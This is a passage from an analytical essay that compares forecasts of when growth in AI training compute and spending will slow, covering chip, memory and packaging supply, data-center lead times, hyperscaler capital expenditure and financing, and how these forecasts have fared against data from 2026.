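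That puts the trillion-dollar stock around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. They published no formula for the delay, but a simple reconstruction gives a similar date. If lead times grow by a year with each tenfold increase, each yearly step of 2.2 times adds about 0.34 years (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34). These delays accumulate if the company begins each step only after finishing the previous one.

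| Step | Compute stock | Year on trend | Extra wait for this step, in years | Total delay, in years | Year with delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | 2026 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 2026 |
| 2 | $73 billion | 2027 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 2028 |
| 3 | $160 billion | 2028 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 2030 |
| 4 | $351 billion | 2029 | 1.37 | 3.4 | 2032 |
| 5 | $773 billion | 2030 | 1.71 | 5.1 | 2035 |

Growth slows from 2.2 times a year to about 1.8 during the first step and about 1.3 during the fifth.

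The five-year delay assumes that each step waits for the one before. If the company instead ordered each step on its trend date, only the last step's extra wait would delay the $773 billion stock, which would arrive in 2032. Fewer, larger steps would also shorten the delay. With tenfold steps, which Edelman and Ho use as an example elsewhere in the article, the total delay would be about 2.7 years.

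The delay also depends on how much lead times grow with each tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho's headline estimate was a year, but they wrote in their caveats that the growth might be only 4 months instead of 8. In the reconstruction, 8 months gives a delay of 3.4 years and 4 months gives 1.7 years. They were confident about the direction of the effect but much less confident about its size.

The 2025 paper lists several reasons the slowdown might be milder. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes up to two years. A government could speed up construction with an "AI Manhattan Project," and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before its release, which would shorten the wait for evidence. Robots and AI systems might one day speed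 up construction and design.

Colossus is strong evidence that a determined company can build a data center quickly. It is weaker evidence about the bottom rows of the table, because xAI bought chips that existing factories could make. A company that wanted ten times as many chips would depend on how quickly manufacturers could add capacity.

### Elastic limits that move slowly

Carey set a fixed ceiling on spending, whereas Edelman and Ho assumed every limit could rise and forecast how slowly each would do so. Evidence that manufacturers always expand when customers pay therefore does not refute their forecast. A critic would have to show that manufacturers expand just as quickly at $300 billion as at $3 billion, or that companies start the next expansion before the last one pays off.

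The lead-time forecast is also easier to check than a forecast of a budget ceiling, because lengthening lead times should start to slow growth within a year or two, whereas a budget ceiling could still lie ahead after years of fast growth.

One weakness is that the model applies to a single company's compute stock. Edelman and Ho noted that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking compute from other work. A company can also rent chips that someone else ordered years earlier. Factory lead times therefore apply most directly to the world's chip supply.

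### Packaging, memory and wafers

An AI chip combines three components that only a few companies can make. TSMC prints the processors on wafers of silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC also does the packaging, mainly with a process called CoWoS.

The scarcest of the three inputs has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used. From late 2024 to early 2025 they used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. That shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, but memory then ran short. By the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all the world's HBM, which made up about two-thirds of the cost of their chip components, up from half at the start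 of 2024.

Packaging is the fastest of the three to expand. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Chen attributes the monthly figure in the title to market rumors. Demand has nevertheless caught up with capacity again. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July.

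Memory supply takes longer to expand. SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that the shortage would probably last until 2030, partly because new capacity takes time to build and newer production processes are harder to introduce. Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported from the company's earnings call that customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could supply, and that it considered its output through 2029 effectively sold out. Some customers had chosen stacks of 8 memory chips instead of 12 to spread the limited supply across more processors. Samsung also expects memory to stay scarce in 2028. It told investors that even if chipmakers invest more in 2027, they need time to build plants and install machines, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

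Both companies profit from scarcity, so they have an interest in persuading investors that it will last. But their customers are acting as if it will. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 of them, usually for five years and with deposits, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

Wafers were the loosest constraint in 2024 and 2025 because AI chips took only about 11 percent of the leading-edge supply. AI chip designers could get more wafers without new factories by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. That reserve won't last at recent growth rates. If AI chip designers doubled their use of wafers each year while total output grew 30 percent, their share would rise from 11 percent in 2025 to about 40 percent in 2028 and 95 percent in 2030.

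In September 2026, TSMC already could not meet demand for its two most advanced processes, 3nm and 2nm (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that, because customers kept raising their forecasts, he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (Zheng, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

TSMC is expanding faster than the table of lead times might suggest. It has nearly 25 projects under way and has added plans for another 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with mass production due in the first half of 2028. It has also moved up production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. These details come from Zhang's (2026) summary of its October earnings call, *台积电法说会*. If the Tainan factory opens on time, TSMC will have needed much less than the four to five years that Edelman and Ho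 allowed for a new plant, though it is adding to a site where it was already expanding.

Further up the supply chain, ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), which would total 69 percent over two years. ASML now says this will not fully meet demand and is looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*).

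### Whether buyers could pay for more factories

Chip factories cost little compared with what buyers pay for the chips. Patel and Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, called this the "fab CapEx overhang." TSMC had spent about $150 billion on capital investment over five years, an average of $30 billion a year. Nvidia used 20 percent of TSMC's capacity, so its share was about $6 billion a year. Patel and Dean estimated that Nvidia would turn this $6 billion into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Nvidia's earnings that year could have covered all of TSMC's capital investment over the previous three years.

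If chip buyers are willing to pay so much more than the factories cost, they could also pay manufacturers to build more factories. Patel and Dean expected the same to hold for most data-center components and warned readers not to "underrate the elasticity of supply."

Events since then partly support them. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about twice its earlier yearly average, and analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines in them.

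Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because they would bear the loss if demand fell. A chip factory must stay busy for years to pay for itself. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built factories without customers and ran them below 80 percent of capacity. Patel and Dean write that gas-turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s for a rise in electricity demand that never came, and nearly went bankrupt.

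SK Hynix is expanding cautiously, though clearly not for lack of money. It made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the minimum it plans to invest in capacity over the whole year, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). It will return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off investment gains. Kwon and Park (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that the company is putting up the shells of new factories early but will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires.

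Finishing the shell in advance shortens the lead time because the shell is the slowest part of the work. This resembles the step-by-step investment that Edelman and Ho described, except that here the manufacturer waits for evidence. Long contracts with deposits reduce the need to wait because customers share the risk. Samsung aims to have such contracts for 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity.

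### The forecast against the 2026 data

Growth has sped up since 2025 for the companies in Edelman and Ho's argument. In the reconstruction, OpenAI's growth should have slowed from 2.2 times a year to about 1.8. Instead, its spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic's compute spending roughly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

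Higher prices account for some of the increase. Epoch AI reported in May that the cost of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. But the amount of hardware also grew quickly. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more work per watt, that forecast implies roughly a fourfold increase in OpenAI's computing power that year.

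The example's dollar figures are harder to compare with these results. The $15 billion starting point is close to what OpenAI paid for compute in a year, which is less than its chips would cost to buy. At Patel and Dean's price of about $30 of chips per watt, the chips to fill 1.9 gigawatts would cost around $57 billion. By that measure, OpenAI was further along the lead-time table in 2025 than the example assumed, which makes its continued growth more surprising.

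One explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI took a larger share of chips that others had already ordered. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. In Edelman and Ho's table, renting is the main way to get compute only below $30 million. The two companies together used only about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they had many other users left to outbid. The capacity manufacturers add is growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

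Investors also waited less than Edelman and Ho expected. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was under $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue took off. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. When a company's revenue rises within months of adding chips, its investors get the evidence they want long before the next data center is finished.

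The other half of the argument, that supply responds slowly, has held up better. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude began reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic made peak-hour sessions count more heavily against those limits and blocked some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding tool surged. Heim said companies preferred rationing to raising prices. He said they could not simply build spare capacity, because they could not predict demand and unused chips are extremely expensive.

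In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* compared the supply of AI computing with demand. It estimated how many tokens a second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, and adjusted the result using 111 real tests. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for typical coding work and 500 million for very long inputs. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold a year.

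At those rates, demand for typical coding work would overtake supply in about five months to three years. The estimate covers only about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, and nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models behind the current token counts. If many of those models are small, the tenfold growth overstates the demand for chips. Developers have also kept making inference more efficient. In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity for AI agents, which need long inputs, had grown 4.6 times in a year. That was faster than the May estimate but still less than half as fast as demand.

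The 2026 shortage shows that construction and manufacturing time already limit how much compute companies can get. But chip output can more than double each year and still fall short if customers want ten times as much, so a shortage doesn't mean that growth has slowed. Nor is it evidence that lead times get a year longer with each tenfold increase, the part of the forecast that moved the trillion-dollar date from 2030 to 2035.

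OpenAI's plans point to somewhat slower growth. It expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will grow by a factor of 2 to 2.4 that year, compared with about 3 in each of the previous two years. Factories now under construction will largely determine how many chips manufacturers can make through 2028, so the next two years will test the lead-time argument better than the first year did.

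## The 2025 and 2026 arguments that spending will run out of room

Edelman and Ho expected growth to slow even if customers could pay for everything they ordered. Two other forecasts assume that money runs short. Vladimir Nesov made this argument in 2025 about the cost of one company's training system, and Josh You of Epoch AI made it in 2026 about the whole industry's capital expenditure. Both said spending could keep growing if AI changed the economy enough to pay for it.

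### The cost of the largest training system

Nesov argued, much as Carey had in 2018, that the cost rises every year and will eventually reach a sum nobody will pay. Nesov counted the cost of the whole system behind a training run, including its chips, networking and buildings, while Carey had counted only the cost of a single experiment.

*Slowdown After 2028* compares three generations of AI training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which could together perform 7.2e18 operations a second. The best models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, which could perform 1e20. OpenAI's site in Abilene, with 400,000 to 500,000 newer Blackwell chips, would reach about 1.1e21 in 2026. That is roughly 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 system in four years, or growth of 3.55 times a year.

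The 2024 systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion each, and Nesov estimated Abilene's cost at $22 billion to $28 billion, which meant that cost was growing by a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that pace a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He called the 2028 figure "borderline plausible" and thought the 2030 figure was probably impossible unless AI had become much more capable by then.

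He based the ceiling on what AI companies could earn. Judging by today's technology giants, a product mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in around $100 billion a year. AI that could do people's jobs would compete for a share of wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. Without AI that capable, he thought one company might sustain a $200 billion project every two years, enough to fill 5 gigawatts of data centers with the newest chips.

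Once funding stops growing, each new system improves only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4 times a year. Six years of growth at the earlier rate, from 2022 to 2028, multiply compute by 2,000:

3.55^6 ≈ 2,000

At 1.4 times a year, the same gain takes far longer:

log 2,000 / log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

Nesov therefore expected the next 2,000-fold increase to last until about 2050.

As in Carey's forecast, the exact ceiling matters little, because one five and a half times higher would delay the slowdown by only two years. The slow period would last 29 years if price-performance improved 1.3 times a year, but 16 years if it improved 1.6 times a year.

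His inputs are also slightly inconsistent, because he measured compute growth over four years and cost growth over two. If compute grows 3.55 times a year and costs grow 2.35 times, compute per dollar must improve by a factor of 1.5 a year. If it improves by a factor of 1.4 instead, costs rise about 2.5 times a year and reach $160 billion in 2028 and just over $1 trillion in 2030.

Later data roughly support the trend in compute, since the record for computing power at a single data center has been growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year, but costs have been higher than Nesov expected. Epoch AI estimated that the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost $35 billion and had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is about two-thirds of the compute Nesov expected from Abilene, for 40 percent more money. New Carlisle is only one site, and it uses Amazon's own chips,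 but if other sites cost as much for their compute, companies would reach Nesov's ceiling sooner.

### Disputes over margins, production and chip prices

Nvidia sells its chips for much more than they cost to make. One commenter expected most of this margin to disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of a data center full of Nvidia chips by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov replied that a campus of 100,000 H100s cost about $49,000 per chip, of which the server accounted for about $34,000. Even if nine-tenths of the server's price were margin, removing it would cut the campus's total cost by 62 percent. The same money would then buy about 2.6 times as much compute, which is less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year. If margins fell before 2029, the extra compute would also come during the fast period and make the later slowdown look sharper. According to a later reply in the thread, Nvidia's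 margin is only a quarter of a data center's cost, so removing it would be worth less than a year of growth.

Another commenter counted chips instead of dollars. In this version, the growth of the largest run is the product of three rates:

- the growth in computing power per square millimeter of chip, about 1.35 times a year
- the growth in the area of AI chips that factories produce, about 1.65 times a year
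- the growth in the share of those chips that one run uses, about 1.5 times a year

Together they give growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. The commenter expected growth to slow once one run's share stopped rising and AI companies had used up the spare capacity at TSMC's most advanced factories. After that, production would grow 1.3 times a year and chips would improve 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold gain takes 17 years instead of 22.

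Nesov moved most of the way toward this estimate, by different reasoning. He compared the AI buildout with the dot-com boom, when the largest telecom projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest cloud companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the most one company can invest rises threefold again, and a training system takes two years of investment, the largest system of 2050 would cost $840 billion. That moved his estimate for the end of the second 2,000-fold gain to about 2045. The two then agreed on growth of about 1.55 times a year from 2028 to 2045, though Nesov did not expect it to be smooth. He predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s," followed by faster growth from a lower base.

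Another objection was that he had been too optimistic, because if spending on chips leveled off, Nvidia's research budget would too, and chips might not keep improving at the old rate. Nesov replied that he had taken 1.4 from history as an anchor and did not claim confidence in it. He agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled. At 1.2 times a year, the 2,000-fold gain would take about 42 years.

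He also made the whole forecast conditional on reinforcement learning failing to scale and no other breakthrough arriving before 2045. He did not particularly expect this, but could not confidently rule it out.

### Nesov's 2026 estimates

Nesov redid the projection in 2026, this time starting from electricity. He assumed that a leading AI company would control 10 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2027, 17 at the end of 2028, 28 at the end of 2029 and 40 at the end of 2030, and that it would train its largest model on a quarter to a third of that capacity. The table compares this projection with his 2025 path, which grows by a factor of 1.4 each year after 2028.

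| Year of the model | 2025 path, in FLOP | 2026 estimate, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4e27 | 1.3e27 |
| 2028 | 5e28 | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 7e28 | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 1e29 | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 1.4e29 | 2.2e29 |

The 2026 estimates count 8-bit operations, while the older path counts 16-bit operations. Chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast, so the newer figures are lower on a common measure. They still show a slowdown at about the same time, with the largest run growing about fourfold a year until 2029 and about 1.7 times a year for the next two years.

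Going from 28 to 40 gigawatts in one year would cost about $600 billion at the roughly $50 billion per gigawatt quoted in the earlier discussion. That is much more than the $200 billion every two years that Nesov thought in 2025 a company could sustain. He now bases his predicted slowdown on an outside estimate of how much AI capacity the world will build, rather than on a ceiling for one company's budget.

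### The share of the world's chips left to take

In the 2025 discussion, Nesov dismissed one company's share of the chip market as a ratio of two unrelated numbers, at least when the share was not extreme. Josh You's argument is about what happens when the share gets large.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 was 15 to 20 percent, or 20 to 30 percent with xAI included. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI guessed that their frontier labs received only about half of that, because the companies also use it for recommendation systems and Google rents much of its share to customers. The remainder probably went largely to smaller developers and to running openly available models.

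OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the industry by taking chips from other users. Josh You illustrated how long that can last with a scenario in which the two start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share then rises by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. The table starts this scenario at the end of 2025 and adds two other combinations.

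| Growth of the two companies | Growth of the world's stock | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.5 times a year | Late 2029 | Mid-2033 |
| 4 times a year | 3 times a year | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| 4 times a year | 2.5 times a year | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 |

World supply has been growing closer to 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for newly sold chips, than to 3 times. The total stock tripled in 2025, partly because it was still small after the 2023 surge in sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times over a recent year.

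Supply may grow faster again as new chips arrive. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's total, mostly because Broadcom shipped more chips and partly because each was more powerful.

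Anthropic is also growing faster than OpenAI, so the likely date lies between the extremes in the table. Competition from other labs would bring it closer. In September 2026, Epoch AI published median estimates of the compute each lab used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
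| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million |

The total, 6.1 million, is about 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. If all five labs quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use everything by spring 2029. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year, they would do so by early 2028. These dates are upper limits on how long the pattern can last, because cloud companies have promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 because xAI was willing to give it up, and Josh You suspected Anthropic had paid a large premium.

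### Fourfold growth from a trillion dollars

Once the leading labs have most of the available chips, their compute can grow only as fast as world production. For their compute to keep quadrupling each year, chipmakers and data-center builders would have to quadruple their output each year too.

Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. At that rate, quadrupling compute every year would require spending to grow by a factor of about 3.1 annually. Gains were faster in 2025, when the largest cloud companies increased capital expenditure by about 70 percent while new computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.7, which implies about 1.6 times as much compute per dollar. If that pace continued, spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. Josh You wrote only that capital expenditure would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

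The table covers all three rates. Its percentages are based on an assumed world output of about $110 trillion in 2026, growing 5 percent a year in dollars. The 2026 figure is consistent with his remark that $1 trillion is almost 1 percent of world output.

| Yearly growth in spending | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Share of world output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $4 trillion | $8 trillion | 6% |
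| 2.5 times | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $6.3 trillion | $16 trillion | 12% |
| 3.1 times | $1 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $29 trillion | 22% |

Spending has to more than double, so $8 trillion is the minimum. That is about a quarter of current US GDP, more than ten times the share that Lohn and Musser gave for the Apollo program. Investors could supply that much only if AI were already speeding up economic growth, and Josh You concluded that the trend "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon."

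He expected a "new regime" within a few years, in which the leading labs grow more slowly, come to dominate the AI industry, or both, but he did not call it a wall. Companies that spend the same amount every year still add chips and can keep training new models with the compute they have.

Growth in the world's stock of AI compute could slow gradually after spending stops rising. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, and owners retire no old chips. The stock would grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and the annual factor would slowly approach 1.3. Growth in Nesov's training systems slows more abruptly, from 3.55 times a year to 1.4, because he assumed that a company buys each system new. The slowdown would be more gradual for a company that could keep adding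 old chips to its largest run, perhaps across several sites.

### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

Spending has not slowed so far. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Their combined guidance for the full year rose from at least $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. In October the top of that range fell to $740 billion because Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion, while the bottom stayed the same because Meta raised the bottom of its own range. Microsoft blamed other companies' late deliveries of capacity, so its cut reflects a shortage of supply and is weak evidence about its willingness to spend.

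Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than this year's $220 billion, and Google expects a significant increase. Analysts differ on the total partly because they count different companies:

- Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extended the trend for five companies, including Oracle, to $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.
- Moody's, a credit rating agency, added the cloud provider CoreWeave to those five and forecast $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).
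- S&P Global Ratings, another agency, included SpaceX, which owns xAI, and forecast more than $1.3 trillion in 2027, as 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reported.
- TrendForce, a research firm, counted nine companies, four of them Chinese, and forecast $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

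TrendForce expects growth to fall from 106 percent in 2026 to 60 percent in 2027. That is still fast, and TrendForce had recently raised that forecast from 50 percent.

Longer forecasts show a much sharper slowdown. In December, S&P Global Market Intelligence, a sister business of the S&P rating agency, forecast that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 through 2030, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Starting from Epoch AI's $770 billion for 2026, that total implies average growth of about 20 percent a year. If growth stayed at 70 percent, the five would spend about $14.5 trillion. With compute per dollar improving 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, 20 percent growth in spending would expand new computing capacity by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year, compared with 2.5 recently.

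Analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending, however. Between January and July 2026, their forecast for that year's AI capital expenditure rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The $5.8 trillion forecast had also risen by $500 billion since August. Five-year estimates like these probably reflect analysts' caution as much as the companies' plans.

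### How the companies pay

For most of the boom, cloud companies paid for data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the five companies' cash spending on property and equipment had grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while operating cash flow had grown 23 percent. If they continue, the two trends cross around the third quarter of 2026, or anywhere from the second quarter to the fourth depending on when the cash-flow trend starts.

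The results were close to that forecast. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which means they spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's trend lines had shown Google reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year. A fine from the European Commission and a purchase of chip inventory deepened Google's shortfall. Over 12 months, the four companies Fitzgerald tracks still had $62 billion left over, 70 percent less than a year earlier.

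Moody's compared the $800 billion that the six companies in its analysis are expected to spend in 2026 with the $644 billion in cash they generated, after dividends, in the year to June. That cash would cover about four-fifths of the spending, and the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings for the rest. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also describes growing use of large leases, which let a company use a data center without paying for it up front.

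The borrowing is still modest for companies of this size. Analysts expect the five largest to have combined net debt (debt minus cash) of $311 billion in fiscal 2027. But their spending commitments, which Moody's mostly leaves out of its debt figures, are much larger. At midyear the five had about $770 billion of adjusted debt and $2.8 trillion of promised spending, including $1 trillion of data-center leases that had not yet begun. Google alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments in October.

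The gap between capital expenditure and operating cash flow would widen quickly if both of Epoch AI's trends continued. The table assumes that both are $800 billion a year in late 2026.

| Year to late | Capital expenditure at 70% growth | Operating cash flow at 23% growth | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
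| 2029 | $3.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 2030 | $6.7 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

By 2028 the five would have to raise more in one year than their total adjusted debt in mid-2026. The financial strain would then come at about the time Nesov expected, even if spending only continues its current trend and doesn't grow faster, as it does in Josh You's example. Cash flow could grow faster as AI services earn more. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and Microsoft's grew 48 percent, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40 percent in each of the next two years. But to keep up with capital expenditure, operating cash flow would have to grow about three times as fast as it has so far.

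Much of the expected revenue depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the center of Josh You's argument. They account for about $998 billion of the $2.5 trillion in future business that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have under contract, 金融界 reports. At their current combined spending on compute, about $90 billion a year, they would take 11 years to use what they have agreed to buy. Both still lose money, so they can honor the contracts on time only if their revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding them.

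Investors have started to distinguish between borrowers. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its October results, partly because growth in its search business slowed, while Microsoft's rose. Bonds issued by smaller AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave lost value in the autumn, according to Cailian Press's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). In July S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, citing heavy AI spending and an uncertain path to profit. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said the biggest companies probably also had undisclosed AI debts, such as implicit guarantees for the builders of their data centers. He saw no reason yet to change other ratings, but said that could change if people concluded that spending was no longer sustainable.

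S&P expects its six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. That recovery requires their operating cash flow to grow faster than their capital expenditure for a year or two beforehand. Unless AI revenue grows much faster, capital expenditure would have to grow much more slowly than 70 percent a year before the end of the decade.

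## Whether today's limits differ in kind from the earlier ones

Forecasters have attributed the predicted slowdown to budgets, chip output, traffic between processors, the supply of text, lead times and funding. The table compares the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Quantity | Limit named | Did supply grow in the forecast? | Date given | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Largest experiment | Budgets | No, only chip prices improved | 2022 to 2028 | Tenfold growth ended early, far below any budget limit |
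| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Largest training run | Cost, chip output, traffic between chips | No, chip sales stayed at the 2021 level | By 2024 or 2025 | The tenfold trend had already broken, and growth of 4 to 5 times a year continued |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Largest training run | Spending | No, only chip prices improved | Around 2030, with a 25% weight on 2034 or later | Open; the largest runs of 2025 beat the projection |
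| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Text for the largest model | High-quality text | By 4 to 5 percent a year | Early to mid-2024 | Missed; the revised date is 2028 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest feasible run in 2030 | Power, then chips | Yes | No stall before 2030 | On course |
| Edelman and Ho, 2025 | One company's compute stock | Lead times | Yes, more slowly at each scale | Gradual slowdown, with a trillion-dollar stock in 2035 instead of 2030 | Growth sped up in 2026 |
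| Nesov, 2025 | Largest training system | Funding | No, only chip prices improved | 2028 to 2029 | Open |
| Josh You, 2026 | Compute of the leading labs | Share of the world's chips, then total spending | Yes, threefold a year | Within a few years | Open |

Defenders of the newer arguments say they let supply grow, while the older ones assumed it was fixed. That is true of Edelman and Ho's argument and of Josh You's. But Nesov, like Carey, set a ceiling on what one company could fund and let only chip prices improve. Epoch AI's 2024 study modeled supply in the most detail and found that growth could continue to 2030. So far, forecasters who model supply have mostly predicted a gradual slowdown or a later one.

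A clearer difference is the growth rate each forecast starts from. Carey, and then Lohn and Musser, extended a tenfold annual trend that was ending or had already ended. Later forecasters of compute started from growth of two to five times a year, which companies have sustained for years. Their dates can still be wrong, but not for the reason the first two forecasts failed.

### The same condition, eight years apart

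Carey wrote in 2018 that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years "unless the economy is drastically reshaped." In 2026 Josh You wrote that compute scaling is not sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon." Both made an exception for economic growth driven by AI. Carey thought that enormous gains from a very powerful AI technology might both enlarge the economy and justify the investment. Josh You thought spending could keep doubling if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

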